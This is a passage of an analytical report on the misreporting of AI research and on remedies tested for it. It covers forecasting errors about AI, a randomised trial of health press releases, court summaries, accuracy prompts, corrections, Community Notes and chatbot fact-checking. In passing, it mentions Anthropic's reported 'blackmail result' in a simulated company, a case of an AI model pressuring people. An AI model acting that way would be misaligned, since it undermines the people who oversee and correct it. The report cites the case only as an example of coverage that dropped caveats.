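|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years later |
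| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years later |

The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their estimates back. But mixing the statistics and the people could make the change look much larger, because Kokotajlo's old mode and Lifland's new median are about eight years apart. The project, which chose the title, accepts part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. The "delay" was also soon out of date, because the group's timelines had become slightly shorter again by mid-2026, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

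### Whether bad reporting explains forecasters' errors

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has the best record of how accurate forecasters have been. In 2022 it asked 169 people, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters" with outstanding records of prediction, about risks to humanity and about nearer events that would test their judgement. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes on the 38 questions resolved so far. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred.

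| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

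The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, expecting far more carbon capture by 2024 than engineers achieved. A general reluctance to believe in progress therefore can't explain their errors about AI. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions also didn't correlate with estimates of extinction risk, so a good short-term record isn't enough to decide whose estimate to trust.

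Later forecasts of AI were often too slow as well. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem by about 2050, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, came after three years rather than 27. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored a range of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

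These errors make it unlikely that hype was the main problem. If exaggerated stories had dominated forecasters' thinking, they should have overestimated AI's abilities, but they mostly underestimated them. Todd's case for AGI by 2030 was accused of accepting company hype and cited Toner-Rodgers's discredited materials paper, yet its projections for the end of 2026 were still too slow. Dismissive stories would lead forecasters to expect too little, such as the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, or METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down when reported without its date. But the forecasts in FRI's comparison date from 2022, before any of those stories existed. Hype could also have made forecasts more accurate by accident, if forecasters would have been even more cautious without it.

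Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* comes closer to identifying causes, because some of the 421 people it studied explained their reasoning. Their median forecasts for several tests of AI ability were good, but on a test of hacking skill they expected 62% and the best model got 82%. Epoch AI interprets the explanations to mean that people did not extend the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing alarming scores.

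The biggest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By that December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Applying the forecasters' implied growth rate to the newer figure gives about $22 billion, which would have removed 40% of the error. Epoch AI assumed that revenue would at most triple in a year, as many forecasters did in their written explanations, and got $19.2 billion, which would have removed about a fifth. Either way, most of the error came from underestimating growth. An outdated starting score on a programming test should also have lowered forecasts, but the median forecast was too high, at 88% against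 an actual 81%.

Forecasters overestimated public alarm about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters simply picked a small round number, though reading a lot of frightening headlines could also lead to this kind of error.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of forecasters' error on AI comes from misreporting. Researchers could start by searching for claims known to be false in the 1.7 million words of explanation that LEAP's panellists wrote in their first three surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, and stopped collecting answers on 15 September, about a month before Weil's post. Asking the same experts again in late October would have been a sharper test, because it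 would have shown how far a false report and its correction had moved their forecasts.

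## Changing press releases, papers and court summaries

Forecasters can discount reports they don't trust, but it would be better if fewer distorted reports reached them. The Cardiff group found that much of the exaggeration in health news is already in the press release or the paper, so it tried changing the releases. Courts and AI researchers have also looked for clearer ways to explain their work, but mostly no one has checked whether this made the news more accurate.

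### A randomised trial of press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent in health press releases shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of them to four groups. They suggested rewording the headline and main claims of 64 releases, adding a statement about cause and effect to 79, and making both changes to 80. For the other 89, they suggested an irrelevant change, such as "drink" instead of "beverage".

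The rewording matched the claim to the evidence. The release could say that wine "may increase" cancer risk if the study was observational, meaning the scientists recorded what people did without intervening, or that wine increases the risk if the study was an experiment. The added statement described what the design could show, for example that an observational study cannot establish that wine caused the cancers. Press officers could accept, edit or reject each suggestion.

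The team then collected 2,257 news items, and two people who didn't know which group a release belonged to coded each one. (The paper gives the length of the trial as 20 months, but its dates, September 2016 to May 2017, cover nine.)

Adams and colleagues' intention-to-treat analysis compares press releases by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not the press office followed the suggestion. Their as-treated analysis compares the releases by their published wording.

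| Outcome | By assignment: suggestion against none | Odds ratio (95% interval) | By wording used: present against absent | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% against 52% | 1.2 to 1.9 | 60% against 32% | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| Main claims in the news that matched the evidence | 62% against 60% | 0.7 to 1.6 | 67% against 39% | 1.4 to 5.7 |
| News items with a statement about causation | 15% against 10% | 0.9 to 2.6 | 20% against under 1% | 16 to 156 |
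| Releases that got any coverage (matched claims) | 55% against 55% | 0.7 to 1.3 | 58% against 60%* | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Releases that got any coverage (causation statement) | 53% against 56% | 0.8 to 1.0 | 66% against 52% | 1.3 to 2.7 |

(*These are the figures in the abstract. The body of the paper gives them the other way round.)

Quoting only the right-hand side of the table would suggest that careful wording nearly doubles the share of headlines that match the evidence, while quoting only the left would suggest that it has almost no effect.

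### Why the two analyses differ

Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the suggestion, so only comparing the groups as assigned can show that the trial caused a difference. But the suggestions changed few releases. Of the 144 releases assigned to have their claims matched to the evidence, 55 already matched it and 30 made no causal claim. Press offices rejected the correction in 24 of the remaining 59, so the trial changed the claims in 35. Most releases in the other groups were already careful too, so by publication 76% of release headlines matched the evidence in the groups with the suggestion, compared with 70% in those without.

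Press offices also rejected 45 of the 111 causation statements the researchers proposed. They resisted changes to headlines most, adopting only 9 of 22 suggestions, according to *Claims of causality in health news*.

Comparing releases by their wording avoids this problem, because the wording is what journalists actually read. But press officers chose the wording, so the careful releases may differ in other ways. For example, a careful press officer may work with careful scientists and deal mostly with specialist reporters, who would have written careful stories anyway.

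The two sets of figures are more compatible than they look. The suggestions raised the share of releases with a causation statement from 17% to 40%. If such a statement in a release adds about 20 percentage points to the chance of one in the news, as the comparison by wording suggests, that rise should have increased the share in the news by 4 to 5 points (20% of 23). The trial found 5. The same calculation for main claims predicts 2 or 3 points, and the trial found 2. These small differences are about what a real effect would have produced, but the intervals for both outcomes also include no effect.

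When releases were compared by assigned group, the only significant improvement was in headlines, and it is harder to interpret. The rise from 52% to 56% gives an odds ratio of about 1.2, which should be near the middle of the reported interval but is at its very bottom. Nearly all the gain came from releases for which the researchers suggested both changes, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence. When they suggested only rewording the claims, the figure was 49%, slightly below the control group's 52%. The reported interval would fit a comparison of the 62% with the 52% in the group offered only a causation statement, so it may have come from there.

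The press offices had also improved before the trial could influence individual releases. In 2014 and 2015, under 10% of their releases on observational studies warned about causation, compared with more than 30% of the drafts they sent to the researchers. Adams and colleagues suggest that taking part made the offices more careful, or that the offices that volunteered were already changing. In either case, these nine offices are a poor guide to offices that would not volunteer.

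The coders judged the wording of the news and did not ask readers what they believed. In the later experiments by Isch and colleagues, a methodological label did not significantly reduce causal summaries, so readers may respond less than headlines do.

### Whether caution costs coverage

In the trial, reporters covered releases with and without suggested rewording equally often, although many press officers and scientists assume that reporters will ignore a cautious release. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of coverage. The interval for matched claims is consistent with coverage falling from 55% to about 46% or rising to about 61%.

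Observational evidence points the same way. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues combined 534 releases from leading journals with the 462 university releases from their earlier study. Among releases about observational research, 63% of those with a caveat about causation got into the news, compared with 47% of those without. Releases with a caveat about health advice were covered slightly less often than those without (48% compared with 56%), but there were only 29 of them, so chance could easily explain the gap.

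Press releases with caveats about causation get more coverage, but probably not because of the caveats. Press officers may take more care over studies they expect to be big news, which would explain both the caveats and the coverage. Adams and colleagues raise another possibility, that explicit caveats make a release more credible.

Reporters often pass on caveats from press releases. In the combined sample, 46% of stories mentioned a caveat about causation when the release had one, compared with 10% when it didn't. Only 14% of the releases had one, and Sumner and colleagues warn that reporters might ignore caveats more often if they became common. The trial's figure is lower, at 20%, but its coders were looking for a more explicit statement, so the difference doesn't show that reporters have begun to ignore caveats more often.

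### Before and after the 2014 study

Publicity about exaggeration might lead press offices to exaggerate less, without anyone editing their drafts. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing releases from the first six months of 2014 with those from the first six months of 2015. The first Cardiff study had appeared in December 2014. The releases came from the 20 universities in that study and from the BMJ, which published it, so these press offices were especially likely to have heard of it.

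The share of press releases about observational research that made a causal claim not made in the paper fell from 28% in 2014 (95% interval 16% to 45%) to 13% in 2015 (6% to 25%). The share of news stories that did so went from 30% to 20%, which was not a significant change. These rates are not comparable with those in the group's earlier replication, because here the coders counted only direct causal claims and claims that one thing "can cause" another.

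Even if the share of overstated releases really did fall from 28% to 13%, the share of overstated news stories should have fallen less. About 70% of stories were overstated when the release was, compared with about 15% when the release was careful. Bratton and colleagues calculated that, at those rates, the share of overstated stories should have dropped from about 30% to 22%, which is close to what they found. Their sample of 322 stories was too small to detect a change of that size.

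It's less clear that the first study caused the fall. A reanalysis of the 2011 releases using a similar definition gave 19%, which is within the intervals for both 2014 and 2015. The rate could have stayed near 19%, with an unusually bad sample in 2014 and an unusually good one in 2015. Bratton and colleagues acknowledge this, and also mention staff turnover and pressure from other critics as possible causes.

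The comparison also left out 70 of the 168 releases on observational research because the papers they described already overstated cause and effect. A press office that copied those papers faithfully would have repeated the claims, so scientists and journal editors have to correct some of these claims before anyone drafts a release.

### Summaries written by courts

Courts have a simpler task in one respect, because they can summarise the rulings they write. The UK Supreme Court publishes two summaries. In one, a justice explains the background, decision and reasons aloud in about five minutes, as justices have done since the court opened in 2009. The court has put the videos online since January 2013, as it announced in *Court on camera* (2013).

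The other is a written press summary. Counsel's *Being a judicial assistant at the Supreme Court* explains that judicial assistants, lawyers who support the justices, draft it once the judgment is final. The summary refers to numbered paragraphs of the judgment, so a reporter can check each point, and the UK Supreme Court adds a note that the summary is not part of its reasons. Tom Cross, a judicial assistant in the court's first year, wrote in *Reaching the summit* that the summaries had "proved more accessible to lawyers than non-lawyers", because it is hard to avoid jargon and stay legally accurate. He was more positive about letting journalists read some judgments in confidence before the court announced them.

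A court's own summary can mislead. US Supreme Court opinions come with a syllabus, a summary that the Court's staff prepare, according to Harris County Law Library's *The Publication Procedure of US Supreme Court Opinions*. CNN and Fox producers were reading the syllabus in 2012 when their networks wrongly announced that the Court had struck down the health insurance mandate. SCOTUSblog's *We're getting wildly differing assessments* gives the lawyer Tom Goldstein's account of the events, based on interviews. The rejection of the commerce argument was near the bottom of the syllabus's second page, and the passage upholding the mandate as a tax was two-thirds of the way down the third. Bloomberg's reporters turned the page and published the correct result 52 seconds after Chief Justice Roberts began to speak. CNN's producer reached the tax passage a moment after telling colleagues to go ahead,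 and said "Wait, wait", but the network had already started to publish.

The syllabus was accurate, but it set out the steps of the reasoning in order. A line at the top giving the outcome would probably have prevented both errors. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) now puts one-sentence summaries of recent rulings on its home page. One from November 2026 begins with the statement that the government "is entitled to a stay of the preliminary injunction" that had halted construction of a border barrier. A lawyer would know that this lets building continue during the lawsuit, but other readers might think the government had won the case.

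In 2012 few people could check the networks' reports, because the Court's website failed to show the opinion for about half an hour. The week before, the Court had turned down a request to email the opinion to the press. Goldstein thought the Court should have had a better back-up plan.

Other changes to how the Court releases its opinions have had various purposes:

- In the 1960s it stopped issuing all its decisions on Mondays. It gave no reason, but Time's *A Lesson in the Law* inferred that reporters would have more time to get complex rulings right.
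- In 2015 it began to mark changes that justices make to opinions after their release, as Fix the Court's *Supreme Court Makes Reforms (Though Not the Ones We Were Hoping For)* (2015) reported.
- It has not agreed to broadcast the justices' spoken announcements live. Reporters asked for this in June 2024 and published their letter a year later, having had no reply (Howe (2025), in *Reporters call for live-streaming opinion announcements*).

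Live audio would open the Court to more people, but it might not make early reports more accurate. In 2012 the government's lawyer, Donald Verrilli, was in the courtroom and almost certain he had lost, and Roberts took about six more minutes to reach the part that upheld the law. Chief Justice Earl Warren took a different approach in 1954, withholding copies of the school desegregation ruling from journalists until he had read all of it aloud (Blackman 2015, *CJ Warren Delayed Delivery Of Opinions of Brown v. Board*). The ruling was only 13 pages long, so the wait was short.

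Some newsrooms slowed down after 2012. *News Outlets Wait to Read SCOTUS Decisions Before Reporting on Them* (McMurry, June 2014) describes a CNN anchor who cut short speculation about a ruling and refused to characterise it until colleagues had read it. On Fox that day, an analyst predicted how the justices had divided in a case without having seen the opinion. These are anecdotes from one morning. Waiting also can't help a journalist who reads the whole decision but misunderstands its legal effect, as CNN's headline on the Idaho abortion case suggested ten years later.

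Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these practices makes court news more accurate. The nearest study is Meyer (2021), in *Communicating judicial decisions*, which examined press releases from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Decisions with a press release and high news value were more likely to be covered, but Meyer didn't measure whether the coverage was accurate. Moran (2014), in *Managing the News Image of the Judiciary*, interviewed the staff of British judicial press offices, which exist partly to improve accuracy. In one of Moran's examples, twelve newspapers covered a minor conviction in Leeds, and most gave the fine as £315, when the fine was £150 and the rest was costs and a surcharge.

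*Courting Public Trust and Confidence*, by COSCA, the association of American state court administrators, recommends that courts publish summaries for a general audience. This is advice from people who run courts, and it doesn't extend to the federal courts that decided *Thaler*, *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Garcia*. If a court began to publish summaries for some of its rulings, coders could test their effect by comparing the errors in stories about rulings with and without one.

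### Advice for AI researchers

*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) gives media guidance to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. It adapts general frameworks from the US National Academies and an EU project. Wilson advises researchers to explain what they mean by words such as "reason" and "predict", to use a plainer term where one exists, and to describe a benchmark when they cite a score from it. Wilson also says they should keep expectations realistic by mentioning older successes such as spam filters, which took years to mature, and, when discussing a harmful use of the technology, be ready to explain what its makers should have done instead.

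This advice is sensible, and some of it addresses errors that reporters make. A reader who knows what a benchmark tests is less likely to mistake a score for a general ability. But the guidance concentrates on interviews and commentary, and has little about the press releases that the Cardiff group found influential. It also has no advice to researchers to give the model version and date, which would have helped with METR's result on programmers.

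Wilson reports no experiments. Wilson argues that guides of this kind are useful because journals in other fields publish them and researchers cite them, but this shows demand for the guides, not that they make reporting more accurate. The paper also contains an example of misreporting. In a list of public concerns, Wilson cites the MIT essay study for a claim that writing with AI reduces critical thinking, the same phrase that *Time*'s headline added.

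A few research groups also publish lists of what their results don't show. METR included one in the announcement of its programming trial, noting that the trial was not evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers. Kosmyna and Hauptmann did something similar for the MIT essay study. Some reporters still left out the conditions of both studies. Coverage might have been worse without the lists, but two cases without a comparison group are not enough to tell.

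### Whether the result applies to company launch posts

Reporters probably borrow wording from a company's post much as they do from a university's release. Much AI news starts from such announcements, so careful posts could improve a lot of coverage.

AI companies have different incentives from university press offices, though. The offices mainly want coverage, and the trial's most reassuring finding is that caution didn't noticeably reduce it. A leading AI company will get coverage for a new model however it words the post, but it could lose customers and investors by admitting that a score came from one favourable setup. The trial did not measure sales. Even the press offices that volunteered for the trial, with much less at stake, rejected about four in ten of the suggested corrections. A company would probably reject more, and headlines would be the hardest part to change.

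In 2011, 21% of journal press releases exaggerated a causal claim, compared with 33% of university releases, although scientists were usually less involved in writing the journal releases. Sumner and colleagues suggest that journals have less need to compete for attention because newsrooms already follow their publication dates. If so, AI companies racing to announce similar models would probably exaggerate more than universities do, but this is a guess from one comparison, and journals differ from universities in other ways.

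The trial tested whether claims about causes matched the type of study, whereas launch posts mostly report test scores and comparisons with rivals. The equivalent caveat in a launch post would be a statement of the test conditions. Adams and colleagues expect their result to extend to other kinds of caution, but they write that this "remains to be confirmed".

Companies already publish caveats, as DeepSeek did with its training cost and Anthropic with the blackmail result, but many headlines left them out. In the trial, four in five stories based on a release with a causation statement similarly didn't include one. A condition inside the main claim, such as "in a simulated company" or "for the final training run", would be harder for a reporter to drop than a separate sentence.

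The larger companies publish many minor announcements a year, and could test this cheaply by randomly choosing which of them state the test conditions in the headline. Outside coders could then compare the news stories with the test results, as the Cardiff group did, and the company could check whether the announcements that stated the conditions brought in fewer customers.

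## Changing headlines, sharing and corrections

Adams and colleagues tried to improve health news before publication. Once a distorted AI story is out, an editor can still rewrite the headline, a platform can interrupt people who are about to share it, and someone can publish a correction. Researchers have tested remedies like these for their effects on the accuracy of the text, the accuracy of people's beliefs, and what people share. A remedy can improve one of these without improving the others. A correction at the foot of a web page makes the text accurate but doesn't change the beliefs of readers who never return to the page, and someone who decides not to share a false headline may still believe it.

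Rewriting a misleading headline should help the most people, because it reaches even those who never open the story. In experiments by Ecker and colleagues, readers drew different conclusions from identical opinion pieces under different headlines, so a headline's wording alone can change beliefs. But no one in those experiments read a bad headline and then a better one. For people who have already seen the old headline, the new one works as a correction and has the same limits as other corrections.

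### Prompts to open the article

In June 2020 Twitter began asking some Android users, when they retweeted an article they had not opened, whether they wanted to open it first. The company's announcement, as quoted by Nieman Lab, referred to articles that users "haven't opened on Twitter", so someone who had read the story on a newspaper's own site could get the prompt too.

Three months later the company announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and opened them before retweeting 33% more often. The Next Web called this surprisingly encouraging, but noted that Twitter had not said whether the prompt reduced the sharing of fake news. Relative increases are also hard to interpret without a starting rate. If people had clicked first in 25 of every 100 shares, as in the Facebook data, a 33% rise would bring that to about 33, and about 67 articles would still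 be shared without being opened first.

Facebook tested a similar prompt in May 2021, according to TechRadar. The researchers who found that 75% of Facebook shares came without a click have since recommended such prompts (University of Florida's *Spreading Misinformation with Careless Sharing*). The nearest independent experiments tested other kinds of interruption. *Are you sure?* reports three preregistered studies in which people who had chosen to share a headline saw a pop-up asking whether they were sure, because the news "could be fake". They reconsidered false headlines more often than true ones, but also held back some true ones. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021), people who had to give reasons for judging a headline true or false became 27% less willing to share false headlines and 14% less willing to share true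 ones.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much false news people see. If someone would otherwise have shared 10 false headlines and 100 true ones, the requirement would stop them from sharing about 3 of the false ones and 14 of the true ones.

Opening the article helps only if it is more accurate than its headline, as Bloomberg's story on *Bartz* was. *Fortune*'s story on AI pilots repeated its headline's mistake.

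### Prompts to think about accuracy

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people often share headlines they could recognize as false if they considered it, because on social media their attention is on other things. In a 2020 experiment, their group asked some participants whether a single unrelated headline was accurate. All participants then rated how likely they were to share each of 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. The researchers reported that the question "nearly tripled" the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones.

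Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated the experiment with newer headlines in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021) and found no effect among the first 701 participants. The rules of the replication programme then required a second round. In the pooled sample of 1,583 people, discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, about half the original effect. The prompt made people less willing to share false headlines, whereas in the original experiment it had made them more willing to share true ones.

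The best pooled estimate comes from the original group. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) combines all 20 experiments the group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. It includes the unpublished ones, so no failed experiments are missing, but nobody outside the group contributed data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines from 0.34 to 0.31 and left willingness to share true ones at about 0.40. Pennycook and Rand describe this both as a 10% fall in sharing false headlines and as a 72% rise in discernment. Both figures are correct, but the second is large because discernment was so low to begin with.

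Statisticians still disagree about whether the replication found an effect. Its own analysis gave a p-value of 0.017, without a correction for having looked at the data twice. *Model-averaged Bayesian t tests* reanalysed the data with a method that allows for a few participants with extreme scores, and obtained a Bayes factor of 0.036, which means the results were about 28 times as probable if the prompt had no effect as if it had one. The reanalysis covers one replication, not the 20 pooled experiments, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of test when the effect is small. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that the prompts work on average but that the effect is small and did not appear in every study.

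Unlike these experiments, which asked people what they would share, *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) measured actual sharing. A team at Meta randomly assigned 33 million Facebook users to see either ordinary advertisements or, in a few of the same slots over three weeks, reminders to think about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, 2.6% fewer of those shown reminders shared any in the hour after the first one, about 213 in every 10,000 compared with 219 among those shown ordinary advertisements. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no difference. On Twitter, a separate team showed users about three such reminders a day for at least eight days, and sharing of links to low-quality sites fell by 3.7% to 6.3% among active users who had shared such links before.

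A reduction of 6 people in 10,000 could still matter to a platform with billions of users, because the ads are cheap and nobody has to decide what is true. The prompts are less likely to help with misreported AI research because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, they reduce sharing only to the extent that people already find the content implausible. The claim that "95% of generative AI pilots are failing" sounds plausible, and it came from a well-known business magazine. The Twitter study judged links by the quality of the website, so a link to that story would probably not have counted as misinformation.

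### Whether corrections change minds

Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published the main meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science in 2023, and concluded that the corrections were "on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that the null result came from averaging two different quantities.

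Chan and Albarracin measured a correction's effect by averaging the improvement in belief, counted as positive, and the remaining error, counted as negative. A correction that undoes exactly half the damage therefore scores zero. For example, suppose people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 10. Those who never saw it average 2, those who saw it average 8, and those who saw it and then read a correction average 5. The correction lowered belief by 3 points but left it 3 points higher than if people had never seen the claim, so the two average to zero.

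The correction effect alone was a drop in belief of 0.39 standard deviations (*d* = 0.39, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who read a correction would believe the claim less than the average person who didn't. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, accept this number, which they had reported in the original paper. They defend the average because most of the experiments measured only one of the two quantities, and because studies of failed corrections appeared to be missing from the literature. The second point is a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, distrusts any such average because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies.

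Some papers have misreported the meta-analysis itself, though the two sides dispute how many. Of 52 papers that cited it, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect, which is the opposite of what its data support. Chan and Albarracin counted 6 in the same set. The abstract's phrase "not successful" made the misreading easy, and in their own table Chan and Albarracin mark a later paper co-written by Albarracin as having made the claim.

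Corrections also lose their effect over time. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments with repeated surveys of 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects had largely faded within two weeks. Brief reminders made them last significantly longer. This suggests that newspapers should repeat corrections to AI stories whenever they return to the topic, as *The Decoder* did by labelling its old METR story with the story's original date.

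In these experiments the researchers showed the correction to people who had seen the error. Outside the laboratory, a person who read about the MIT essay study in a Pakistani newspaper on 20 June 2025 had no reason to look at *Time*'s correction three days later. The social network X has better data on this problem than newspapers do, because its public records show when a correction appeared and how far the post had spread by then.

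### Community Notes on X

Community Notes lets X users write a short correction to someone else's post. X shows the note publicly only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. The notes seem reliable. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the notes affect sharing. The study tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. It compared each of these 6,757 with a weighted combination of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, with weights chosen to match how the noted post had spread before its note appeared.

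| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The right-hand figures are smaller because the notes arrive late. When the note appeared, about a quarter of the reposts (11.6 divided by 46.1) and, by the same calculation, about 41% of the views were still to come. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) states that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time a note is published, while *Needs More Ratings* refers to 80% of its engagement. Slaughter and colleagues' numbers fit engagement better than audience.

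A note that appeared within 12 hours reduced a post's total reposts by about 25%, while one that took more than 47 hours reduced them by 0.1%. Very late notes were followed by more views, perhaps because they drew attention to old posts. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 15.3 hours for a post's first helpful note and a mean of 65.7 hours, which is higher because some posts go days without one. In a study of two 2024 hurricanes, ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that only 10% of a sample of popular false claims got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

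Fortune (2025) reported that X had published fewer than a tenth of the 1.76 million Community Notes written up to March 2025. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that users took a median of six to seven hours to write a note and raters took about as long again to reach a verdict, so writing notes faster would remove only part of the delay.

Fewer reposts don't prove that fewer people believe the post. Slaughter and colleagues point out that users may only become more reluctant to endorse it in public, though they also cite an internal analysis by X in which people who saw a note were less likely to agree with the post. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026) reports that a public note can lead people to retract a post they wrote, often quickly. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*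 (2026) found no detectable change in what they posted later.

Since 2025, X has let outside developers' AI programs write Community Notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes the system and reports gains in speed and in the number of helpful notes. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, from September 2025 to March 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a single AI writer. Raters found 13% of its notes helpful and 1.1% unhelpful, compared with 18% and 4.1% of human notes. The AI submitted its notes later, so fewer people rated them, and X's system penalises notes with few ratings.

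A Community Note might work well against a claim like Kevin Weil's, that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, because one link to Thomas Bloom's reply could refute it. Contributors would find it harder to agree quickly on a note about a headline that is merely too strong.

### Help from a chatbot

Readers can also ask an AI system whether a story is true. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with web search, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade people towards the right answer.

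| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after talking to the chatbot against before | +21.3 points |
| New items judged alone after the chat, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items judged alone at the start of a session, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 points (interval −15.3 to +1.7) |

Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 15.3 points, but this was measured at the end of each session, when people had just lost access to the chatbot and may have been tired. The researchers consider the start-of-session score a cleaner indicator of learning, and its decline could be due to chance. The study had no comparison group that never used the chatbot, so it can't establish whether people would have become less accurate anyway. The evidence that the conversations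 taught people little is stronger, because the confidence interval allows for almost no improvement.

The gain with the chatbot would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers first tested the chatbot on 55 items and discarded the six it got wrong, so participants discussed only news that it had already judged correctly. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, but the study can't show how many would have abandoned a right answer if the chatbot had been mistaken. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, found that people's existing beliefs also affect how they respond to an automated fact-checker, though less so when they are told it is 97% accurate.

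*The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons), the lab's own article about the study, states that participants were "21 percent more accurate" with the chatbot, but the gain was 21 percentage points. If people scored 60% alone, for example, a 21-point gain would take them to 81%, which is 35% more accurate. The paper's abstract contains the same error.

Readers of AI news need to be able to check a story's claim against the paper more than they need to tell genuine news photographs from fabricated ones. The MIT essay study and METR's trial were real, and the chatbot could have correctly confirmed that without catching the misreports. Researchers have built parts of a tool that would compare the story with the paper. Wührl and colleagues trained a model to compare findings in papers and news, and the automated checker in *DeepResearchEval* caught one error about DeepSeek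 but made another. Isch and colleagues found that most models overstated less in their summaries when told to be cautious. None of these experiments measured what readers believed afterwards.

### Training and expert review

Courses for journalists and fellowships for AI reporters are meant to improve the text of the news, as are science media centres, which supply journalists with expert comments, and review services such as HealthNewsReview.org, which graded health stories. Their success can't be judged by the number of people trained or stories reviewed. A convincing test of a course would use the Cardiff group's method of comparing stories with their original sources. Coders would check stories that reporters wrote before and after the course, along with stories from the same periods by similar reporters who didn't take it, without knowing who had taken part. Fellowships with more qualified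 applicants than places could choose among them by lot, which would make the comparison a randomised trial.

Expert services need the same checks on their accuracy. New Zealand's Science Media Centre, for example, overstated Anthropic's lattice results in its own summary.

### The remedies compared

The effects below can't be ranked by size, because a change in belief, a fall in reposts and a rise in correct answers are different quantities. The studies covered health, politics and general news, and none reported a separate result for news about AI.

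| Remedy | Outcome measured | Effect | Tested in the field? | Tested on AI news? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested rewording of press releases | Accuracy of text | 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, against 52% | Yes, with nine British press offices | No, health |
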